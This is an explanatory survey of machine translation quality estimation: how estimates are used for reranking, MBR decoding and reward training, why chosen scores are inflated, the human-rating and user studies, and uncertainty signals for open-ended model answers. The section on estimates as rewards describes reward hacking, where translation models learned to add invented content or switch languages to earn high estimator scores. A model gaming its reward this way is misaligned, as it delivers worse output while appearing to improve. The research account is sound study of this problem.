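When a company applies a threshold, the estimator has had no part in producing the translations it scores. Developers also use estimates to improve translations, either by choosing among several candidates or by training a translation model to score well. This often produces better translations, but it makes their scores less trustworthy, because both methods favour translations that the estimator overrates.

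### Three ways to turn an estimate into a target

The simplest method is reranking. A translation model produces several candidates for the same source, an estimator scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a variant that scores partial translations, so the estimates can guide the model as it generates the rest.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference. No reference exists, so the other candidates stand in for one. With M other candidates, each candidate's score is:

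MBR score = (1 ÷ M) × Σ similarity(candidate, other candidate)

Suppose the candidates are "We don't speak Italian.", "We do not speak Italian." and "I don't speak Spanish!" The first two have a similarity of 0.9. The third, which is wrong, has a similarity of 0.4 to the first and 0.3 to the second. The averages are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35, so MBR chooses the first candidate. It rejects the wrong translation only because that translation is unlike the others. If most of the candidates had contained "Spanish", MBR could have chosen that error. MBR also takes more computation than reranking, since it needs 240 comparisons for 16 candidates, while reranking needs only 16 scores.

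The third method trains the translation model with the estimate as a reward, which makes high-scoring translations more likely. Reranking and MBR leave the model unchanged, but training can make an estimator's mistakes accumulate. If the estimator overrates translations with a certain kind of error, the model produces more of them in the next round, and those translations again receive high rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also happens with reward models for open-ended answers.

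### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the true quality of a sentence's candidate translations has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a difference of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

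Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winning score. The chosen translation is about 1.25 better than the average candidate, and its score overstates that gain by another 1.25. Choosing from 100 candidates raises the average winning score to 3.5, but the true gain rises to only 1.8.

The true gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates has a score 2.0 above average, but its true quality is only 0.4 above average. This may partly explain why reranking worked so well when Guerreiro and colleagues used it to replace suspected hallucinations, since some candidates were nonsense and others were correct. There is much less to gain from reranking the output of a strong translation model.

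A second estimator reveals the inflation only if its mistakes differ from the first estimator's. If their errors are uncorrelated, the second will measure the correct average gain of 1.25. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it will measure 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 2.0.

Reranking can make translations worse, because a model's ordinary output is usually better than a random candidate. If the ordinary output is 1.5 above the average candidate in quality, replacing it with one that is 1.25 above average makes the translation worse, even though the score goes up.

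### What human raters found

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods on news and transcribed talks. Annotators rated the translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). One method reranked candidates using only COMET-QE. Another, tuned reranking, combined four estimators with the probability the translation model gave each candidate, using weights chosen to give the best COMET scores on separate texts that had reference translations.

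| Texts | Ordinary output | COMET-QE reranking | Tuned reranking | MBR with COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 |
| English–Russian news | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 |
| English–German talks | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| English–French talks | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

In all four tests, COMET-QE reranking lowered the human ratings but raised the scores from COMET and BLEURT, two neural metrics that use a reference. Checking the COMET scores against BLEURT would therefore have wrongly suggested that the translations had improved. When annotators marked errors in the English-to-Russian news translations, they found 80 critical errors after COMET-QE reranking and 49 in the ordinary output.

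The simple metric chrF fell in all four tests. But it also fell slightly when tuned reranking improved the human ratings for news, so a drop in chrF is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a problem.

Tuned reranking beat the ordinary output in every test, though only the gains on talks were statistically significant. In the Russian news translations, it cut major errors from 239 to 141. Choosing translations by estimated quality can therefore improve them in human judgment, at least when the choice combines several estimators.

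Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the test with a stronger translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 128 candidates per source. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and for some language pairs they were significantly worse.

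Human raters judged translations chosen by MetricX's reference-free version to be worse than greedy output, but not every other metric showed a decline. On a wider set of 14 language pairs, choosing translations this way raised the average score from 82.3 to 84.4 on the largest xCOMET model and from 76.8 to 78.3 on a large CometKiwi model. It lowered the average from 85.2 to 84.4 on COMET and from 77.3 to 75.6 on BLEURT.

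In one Chinese source text, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR with either MetricX or xCOMET chose a translation in which the seller says they don't "have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, but xCOMET gave it a perfect score.

Earlier studies, including some by Freitag, found that people preferred MBR output to greedy output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency. Newer models are already fluent, so choosing by a single metric now improves fluency less and may still reduce accuracy. The Kovacs study used only one rater per translation and one translation model, so this explanation needs more testing.

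Combining metrics worked better. A program ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination significantly outperformed greedy decoding overall. It can avoid errors like the one about stock, because CometKiwi and COMET scored that translation below the greedy one, but not errors that raise a translation's score on most of its metrics.

### Estimates as rewards

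Researchers trained translation models on human feedback before modern estimators existed. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a small set of human ratings significantly improved translation, and that the best results came from using a reward estimator trained on those ratings.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used newer estimators as rewards. In each round, the model produced eight candidate translations of each source text and trained on the one that a version of COMET-QE scored highest. The rewards were sometimes badly wrong. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky got 2.84. The same translation followed by five invented tips, such as "Never drink alone", got 5.60, and a translation into German instead of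 English got 4.58.

Such errors were rare early in training but could become much more common later. The worst case was an NLLB-200 model translating between Ukrainian and English or Czech. Its average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while its BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, because much of the output was in the wrong language. The failure was visible in the BLEURT scores here, unlike in the 2022 reranking tests.

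A simple rule fixed the problem by rejecting any candidate in the wrong language or with an abnormal length for its source, and BLEURT then rose to 65.9. With a different base model, Llama 2, training on the same languages raised BLEURT from 58.6 to about 69.5 with or without the rule, so reward hacking doesn't always occur. Using the method with about 10,000 untranslated sentences improved Llama 2 more than further training on as many as three million sentence pairs.

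Professional translators compared Llama 2's output before and after training with the rule. They judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Because ties are included, these figures don't show how often the translations improved. The rule can't detect a fluent hallucination of normal length, and language identification is unreliable for rare languages.

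Newer estimators have similar weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested MetricX-24 without references, on a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is worst. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, the metric gave a Korean translation −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. Training on such scores could teach a model to repeat the source.

Their remedy matches words in the source with words in the translation, and calculates F1 from the share of words on each side that have a match:

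reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1, or −25 if the language is wrong

Suppose a 10-word source has 10 matches in a 20-word translation. Half the translation's words and all the source's words have a match, so F1 is 0.67 and the bonus is 13.3 instead of 20. The 10 unmatched words would have to raise the MetricX score by 6.7 points to make up for the smaller bonus.

In a test on about 1,400 translation directions, this training raised one model's average score from 57.25 to 67.03. Gemini 3 Flash scored the translations with access to references, and it was not used to compute the reward. But words copied from the source match perfectly, so the word-matching remedy encouraged translations that mixed two languages. Liu and colleagues had to add another program to detect and mask the copied words.

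### When the same kind of metric marks the result

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. This interference can occur even when a metric only filters training data. They trained four copies of a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs each, choosing the pairs at random or with CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Still, most metrics scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data, and CometKiwi's selection improved every score, including chrF.

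MBR caused more distortion. Choosing English-to-Chinese translations with COMET raised COMET's scores by almost 2 points on average, even where chrF showed no change. Without interference, a difference that large would normally mean people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET's scores, but by less. Judge models had the same problem. Choosing translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

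Interference also affected WMT's 2024 competition. The translation system Tower-v2 used COMET for MBR, and the organisers' automatic ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi. Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in all 11 in the human ranking.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores with MintAdjust. They trained a regression to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores, using translations that were not chosen with COMET, and then used its predictions in place of COMET's scores for the translations that were. In comparisons between Tower-v2 and other strong systems, this raised agreement with people from 0.678 to 0.685. Over all comparisons, it made almost no difference. Some variants did better, but the other metrics' scores are also somewhat inflated, and the regression can't fully remove that inflation.

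### Removing tuned systems from the 2025 results

When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that developers might have tuned to metrics, UvA-MT's scores for the remaining systems agreed less with human judgments, but several other estimators' scores agreed more.

| Estimator or metric | All translation systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022) | 0.709 | 0.770 |
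| MetricX-25 (reference-free) | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |

COMET and MetricX improved considerably, as we would expect if developers had tuned some systems to them. GEMBA-v2 and chrF hardly changed. GEMBA-v2 was still ahead of COMET and MetricX, so tuning explains only part of its lead.

This evidence is suggestive, but the organisers selected systems without checking how developers had built them. They kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, so the two groups differ in more than tuning. The sentinel's large gain is also ambiguous. Developers had little reason to tune their systems to a model that can't see the source, but the sentinel shares an encoder and some training data with COMET, so tuning to COMET could have inflated the sentinel's scores too.

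Choosing translations to score well may soon affect judge models' scores too. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) averaged scores from two judge models with those from MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi to limit the influence of any single metric. But some participants had already used the same judging method as a reward.

The average can also hide large disagreements. For English to Egyptian Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter model, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth. All three trained metrics scored the smaller model higher, while both judges scored Gemini higher. GPT-4.1, for example, gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. The average can't show which group is right, and three of the five scores in it come from trained metrics.

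WMT uses human ratings for its official ranking for this reason, but it can't afford them for every system. Kocmi and colleagues used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for people to rate, and the other systems' automatic ranks were final. A system with inflated automatic scores could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

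## Studies of people who use quality estimates

An estimator can agree with human ratings without helping the person who sees its estimates. An editor might have found the same errors anyway, and someone who can't read the translation may not know what to do with a score. Researchers have tested whether estimates help by showing them to people while they work. The results differ between professional translators, who can check a warning themselves, and people who can't read the translation.

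### Coloured flags for translators

*MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2015) tested quality estimates in the kind of software translators normally use. Four professionals edited an Italian machine translation of an 847-segment English IT manual. For each segment, two saw a coloured flag and two saw a grey one. Green meant that editing the translation should be faster than translating from scratch, and red meant the opposite. The colours came from a separate classifier for each translator, trained on the 17 hand-built features from WMT's 2012 baseline. They were right about 80% of the time.

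The translators took 8.1 seconds per word with coloured flags and 9.6 with grey ones. This 16% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), because the translators' individual averages ranged from 2.3 to 13.8 seconds per word. After adjusting for each person's usual speed, Turchi and colleagues found that translators were faster on the segment with the coloured flag in 51.7% of comparisons. This was slightly but significantly more than the 50% expected if the flags had no effect (p = 0.039).

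The gain was clearer, at 0.66 seconds per word, for segments of 6 to 20 words that needed a moderate amount of editing. These are plausibly the segments where it is hardest to decide whether to edit or start again. But the researchers compared three length groups at ten levels of quality, so one combination could show a clear gain by chance.

Translators changed about 24% of the words with either kind of flag, so the green flags don't seem to have made them careless.

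### Highlighted errors

Later trials marked doubtful words instead of whole segments. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals edited biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. For each language, three translators worked without highlights and three worked with each of these kinds:

- errors predicted by xCOMET
- words whose probability varied most when the translation model ran repeatedly with dropout
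- words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same text

None of the three kinds of highlight made translators consistently faster, not even the third, which shows what a much better detector might offer. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts and two thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest this is because checking a highlighted medical term takes time, while a style error in a post is quick to fix.

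Highlights also affected how much people edited. Translators into Italian changed 28% of the text that xCOMET had highlighted, while those who couldn't see the highlights changed 14% of the same text. Some of the extra edits were probably unnecessary. Translators into Dutch showed no such increase. Each group had three translators, so personal habits could explain part of the difference.

The highlights helped most clearly with severe errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, such as reversed negations and changed numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. Even so, most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors, and several found them distracting.

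Eight English-to-Dutch translators showed a similar pattern in a trial that van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Smarter edits?*. Each translator worked without help, with xCOMET's highlights, with highlights on the words that a language model had changed in its own correction, and with those highlights plus the suggested corrections. The texts contained planted critical errors, 32 for each way of working. Translators corrected 62.5% of them without help, 90.6% with either kind of highlight and 84.4% with suggestions. (The counts printed beside these percentages don't match them, but the percentages fit the design of the trial.)

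These figures overstate how much the detectors would help. xCOMET had marked only 11 of the 16 different planted errors, and the researchers highlighted the other five by hand. If translators correct 90.6% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the rest, they would have corrected about 82% of the planted errors with xCOMET's highlights alone. The figure would be lower if they relied on the highlights and checked unmarked text less carefully.

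The trial found no gain in speed or overall quality, although with eight translators it could have missed a modest one. The translators' impressions were unreliable. Six of the eight thought the suggestions had made them faster, but average speed hardly changed. Five thought the highlights made no difference to the errors they found.

More accurate highlights may not solve the problem. According to van Tellingen and colleagues, a 2021 study by Shenoy and others argued that a detector needs an F1 of at least 80% to support editors. That may be unattainable, since even human annotators fell far short of it when Perrella and colleagues compared them with one another. The two studies may not have calculated F1 in the same way, however. In *QE4PE*, even highlights based on other professionals' edits didn't reliably save time. The evidence that highlights help catch a few dangerous errors is stronger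 than the evidence that they speed up editing.

### People who can't check the translation

A professional translator can dismiss a false alarm by reading the sentence. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when they lack the language skills to check a translation and have no quality estimate. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to retrace a fictional visitor's steps using Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, participants chose between two photographs.

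In one message, the fictional visitor had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which suggested a decorated floor. This was mistranslated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes. Errors like this made participants without strong Spanish choose the wrong photograph significantly more often, but didn't make them less confident. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these users often relied on translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they assumed the translations were correct.

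Such users need help with what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting good outputs and rejecting bad ones. Studies should measure both, because someone who rejects every translation will never pass on a bad one but will also get no benefit from the good ones.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty saw a label based on the score from a 2021 version of COMET-QE, such as "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source." The other 35 saw the Chinese translated back into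 English.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the score for each decision is:

score = ±100 × confidence ÷ 5, positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong

A right decision with a confidence of 5 scores 100, and a wrong one with a confidence of 3 scores −60. With quality estimates, the physicians' average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6.

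Back-translation was much better for the dangerous translations. The table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision about four of them, with risk ratings from three bilingual physicians.

| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk | With quality estimates | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| A drained knee | High | 37% | 91% |
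| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
| Restarting epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

A fifth of the physicians who saw quality estimates would still have given a patient the life-threatening translation, partly because the labels were inaccurate. Nine of the 28 translations posed at least a moderate risk, but the estimator gave only two of these its worst label and gave two others its best. Newer estimators might do better. But the physicians were more confident about using the estimates in clinical work (2.6 out of 5) than about using back-translation (1.6), although back-translation protected patients better.

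Quality estimates scored best on the overall measure because they helped physicians accept adequate translations, and the measure penalises rejecting a good translation as much as accepting a bad one. A hospital would probably consider a wrong dose much worse than an unnecessary call to an interpreter. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences. They cite a 2019 evaluation in which 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions posed a risk of significant harm, so in ordinary use physicians would see far more good translations that they could reject by mistake.

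### Four ways to show a problem

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared more kinds of feedback. They analysed decisions by 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish, who had to say whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour. Five bilingual annotators had judged the translations, and the researchers chose ten that were safe and ten that needed review. Participants decided first without help and then with one of these:

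- xCOMET's error highlights on the Spanish text
- a short assessment of the translation by Llama 3, a language model
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of questions and answers about the content

The table of questions came from an earlier method by the same researchers, *AskQE* (2025). A language model extracts facts from the English source and writes questions about them. It then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the Spanish. Suppose the source says that some patients have very mild symptoms. If the answers to "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" are "very mild" and "severe", the translation may be wrong. The study showed matching answers in orange and different ones in blue.

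About 18 people used each kind of feedback, making 180 decisions about safe translations and 180 about unsafe ones. These percentages come from the researchers' counts of changed decisions:

| Feedback | Safe translations accepted, before → after | Unsafe translations rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 74% → 76% | 46% → 53% |
| Language model's assessment | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
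| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Questions and answers | 77% → 84% | 54% → 69% |

Appropriate reliance means rejecting unsafe translations and accepting safe ones. With the language model's assessments, participants rejected 28 more unsafe translations but accepted seven fewer safe ones. The drop of seven could easily be chance, but it shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Overall accuracy in this group rose, even though someone who mainly wanted to share good translations would have been slightly worse off.

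Back-translation and the question table improved both halves. Highlights helped least, which is not surprising since they mark words the user can't read. The question table led to significantly better decisions than highlights or the model's assessments, but not significantly better than back-translation, which is simpler. People who used the question table still accepted 31% of the unsafe translations.

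Ki and colleagues conclude that feedback works better when it helps people compare the meaning for themselves than when it gives them a verdict. This is plausible, but the types of feedback differed in quality as well as form. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and a verdict from a stronger judge model might have helped people more than the question table did.

The question table also has weaknesses. Its questions come from the source, so they may not reveal content that the translation added. Its answers come from a back-translation, which can introduce or hide errors.

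### Small samples and imagined consequences

These studies involved few texts as well as few people. Every participant in the sharing study judged the same ten unsafe translations, most of which contained errors that the researchers had inserted. The four methods might have ranked differently with another ten. Earlier evidence on back-translation was less favourable. In a 2021 study by Zouhar and others, back-translation made people more confident when they wrote messages in a language they didn't know, but it didn't improve the translations.

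The decisions also had no real consequences. The neighbour was imaginary, and Mehandru and colleagues told the physicians to ignore legal liability and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. Physicians without an interpreter might reject more translations, and those at the end of a busy shift might not read the back-translation at all.

The proportion of errors also affects how often warnings are right. Half the translations in the sharing study were unsafe, so warnings were often correct. In ordinary use, where errors are rarer, a larger share of warnings would be false alarms, and users might learn to ignore them. Some translators in *QE4PE* already ignored the highlights because some errors had not been highlighted. A short experiment can't show how people would behave after months of such warnings.

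### Use by companies and public services

Evidence from commercial use consists mostly of company statements. In Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing*, a scientist at Unbabel, which developed xCOMET, says that highlights improved the quality of the company's delivered translations. Unbabel had not collected data on editing time. For difficult content, such as creative marketing translations, it shows only its model's high-confidence highlights to avoid false alarms.

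The head of ModelFront, another company, told Slator that its customers skip human editing for segments that are verified automatically. The trials with translators don't test this use, because the translators were responsible for every segment. Skipping segments almost certainly saves time, but Slator's article gives no figures for how many errors reach readers.

AIDA Agents is a platform that uses several language-model agents to translate, rate and correct text. In the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026), its developers report that 70% to 98% of segments in an industrial benchmark were ready to publish without human editing. They were evaluating their own product, and the range is wide. At the low end, 30% of segments would still need an editor, and the platform would have to identify which ones.

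The same proceedings describe MaTIAS, a public-service project that tried out a multilingual notification tool in seven Belgian reception centres. The researchers evaluated the translations twice, found large differences between languages, and judged those in Tigrinya too poor to use. An evaluation like this can keep an unsuitable language out of a service, but staff can't use it to identify which notifications in other languages are wrong.

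## Uncertainty signals in open-ended language-model answers

The confidence signals that researchers developed for translation models can be used with any language model that writes one token at a time, because it produces the same kind of probabilities. Researchers have also used them to judge summaries, biographies and answers to questions. The main difference is that these tasks give the model more freedom. A translation has to convey what its source says, whereas a summary can leave things out and an answer can include any of several relevant facts. Even in translation, a low probability can reflect a choice between good options, and a model with more freedom has many more good options to choose from.

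### Summaries and translations under the same test

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested the same signals on summarisation and translation. The researchers trained one model to summarise BBC news articles and another to translate English into French, then gave both models less familiar material. The summarisation model sometimes failed badly, for example by summarising CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

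One signal was perplexity, which rises as a model's average log-probability falls. It failed to detect the change from BBC articles to CNN and Daily Mail articles, giving lower (more confident) scores to summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The other signal measures how unfamiliar an output is. A program averages the model's internal numbers over the whole output, calculates how far that average is from typical training examples, and subtracts its distance from general web text.

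The table shows rank correlations with quality, signs reversed where necessary so that higher is better. The quality measures were human ratings from 1 to 5 for summaries and scores from the metric BLEURT for translations. For summaries, the separate checker was a model that tests whether the article implies the summary, and for translations it was a reference-free version of COMET.

| Signal | Summaries, familiar material | Summaries, all material | Translations, familiar material | Translations, all material |
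|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Unfamiliarity of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Separate checker | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

Perplexity predicted quality better than unfamiliarity did for translations, but unfamiliarity did better on the full collection of summaries. Combining the two worked best for both tasks when all the material was included. Among the BBC summaries, unfamiliarity had almost no correlation with quality, so it mainly identifies kinds of text that the model summarises badly and can't pick out the bad summaries of familiar articles.

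Ren and colleagues use the term "selective generation" for withholding the outputs that look worst, which is selective prediction applied to generated text. Combining perplexity with unfamiliarity left the highest average quality among the remaining outputs at almost every rejection rate. For translation, perplexity alone was better than unfamiliarity alone at rejection rates below about 65%.

### Which methods kept their rank

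These were small models built for one task. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared a much longer list of methods on general language models. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, comes from discarding the most doubtful outputs and tracking the average quality of the rest:

ratio = (method's area − random area) ÷ (perfect area − random area)

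Each area lies under the curve that plots average quality against the share of outputs discarded. A ratio of 1 means the method discards outputs in the ideal order, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative ratio means it tends to discard the good ones.

The table gives results for Mistral 7B. Average similarity is the method Fomicheva and colleagues used for translation in 2020, but with a different measure of shared wording. Agreement in meaning also compares several sampled outputs, but uses a model that judges whether one text implies another. In self-evaluation, the model that produced the output judges whether it is true.

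| Method | Trivia questions | Maths problems | News summaries | German–English, scored by COMET | German–English, scored by AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Average token entropy | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Average similarity | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
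| Agreement in meaning | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Self-evaluation | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Average similarity continued to work well outside translation, unlike token entropy. Token entropy was the best of these methods for German translations scored with COMET, but for summaries it was worse than discarding outputs at random. The other model tested, Stable LM 2 12B, showed the same reversal.

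The last two columns cover the same translations, but the best method depends on the quality score. AlignScore uses a model to check whether an output and a reference agree in content. Agreement in meaning relies on a similar check, which may explain part of its lead on that score. The results for summaries are also less solid than they look, because Mistral's summaries averaged an AlignScore of only 0.07, compared with 0.81 for its German translations, so the test mostly separated bad summaries from slightly better ones.

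The ratio for the probability of the whole output also varied with output length, from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to only 0.26 for those longer than 210. The ratio for agreement in meaning barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. The shortest outputs were probably letters in a multiple-choice test, so the type of task changed along with the length.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which also appears in the table, measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

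1. The model answers the question several times with random sampling, so the answers can differ.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups. If the probabilities aren't available, it uses each group's share of the answers instead.

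semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples fall into these groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
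| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If all ten answers had meant G12C, the semantic entropy would be zero, even if no two used the same words. A method that counted each wording as a separate answer would give ten differently worded answers an entropy of 2.30, whether or not they agreed in meaning.

In their main test, Farquhar and colleagues gave six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, five sets of questions to answer in a sentence. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for self-evaluation. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.687, and it did worse on questions unlike its training examples.

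Semantic entropy's advantage was less clear in LM-Polygraph, where the simple probability of the output beat it on trivia questions. The reference answers to those questions average about four tokens, so there is little variation in wording for semantic entropy to remove. For short answers, sampling and comparing ten answers may not be worth the extra computation.

### Long answers split into claims

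Two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts, so comparing whole paragraphs would make a model look unsure when it had only chosen different facts. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, which they labelled true or false by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. AskQE checks translations in a similar way, but it can take one set of answers from the source text.

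Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than self-evaluation did. But when the researchers rejected the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful, the claims left by self-evaluation were slightly more accurate than those left by semantic entropy.

Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods in LM-Polygraph, needs only one answer from the model. At each word, it leaves out any alternatives the model might have written that would neither repeat nor contradict the claim. Suppose a biography contains "She was born in 1962", and the model's probabilities for the last word were 0.4 for "1962", 0.2 for "1964" and 0.3 for "Paris". The method leaves out "Paris" because a birthplace doesn't conflict with the birth year. The score for this word is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67, and the score for the claim is the product of its words' scores.

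For English biographies by Mistral 7B, this method ranked a false claim as more doubtful than a true one 74% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary probability. For Chinese biographies by another small model, the figure was only 61%. GPT-4 labeled the claims as true or false, and its labels matched human judgments on 98% of a sample of 97 English claims.

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't guarantee a better estimate. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its claim-based method had a calibration error of 0.200 on trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.046 for a prompt with a few examples. The method's discrimination was 0.549, close to guessing. All these claim-level results come from small or old models, so they are weak evidence about long answers from current models.

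### Asking a model how sure it is

In 2022, Kadavath and others studied self-evaluation, scoring each answer by the probability that the model assigned to "True" when asked to judge it. According to Vashurin and colleagues, this score worked better than the answer's own probability for models with at least 70 billion parameters. The near-zero results in LM-Polygraph may therefore reflect the small size of its models.

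Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. With GPT-4o mini, Vashurin and colleagues found that the best prompt for stated confidence had a rejection ratio of 0.44 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling method. On questions about a conversation, sampling did better, with 0.36 compared with 0.28 for stated confidence.

A larger test of stated confidence comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average of:

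(stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower scores are better: a wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, and a right one scores 0.0025. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing would, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

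The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score alone doesn't show that a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this kind of confidence, which is calibrated but uninformative. The model's actual score was 0.103, and lower is better, so its stated confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

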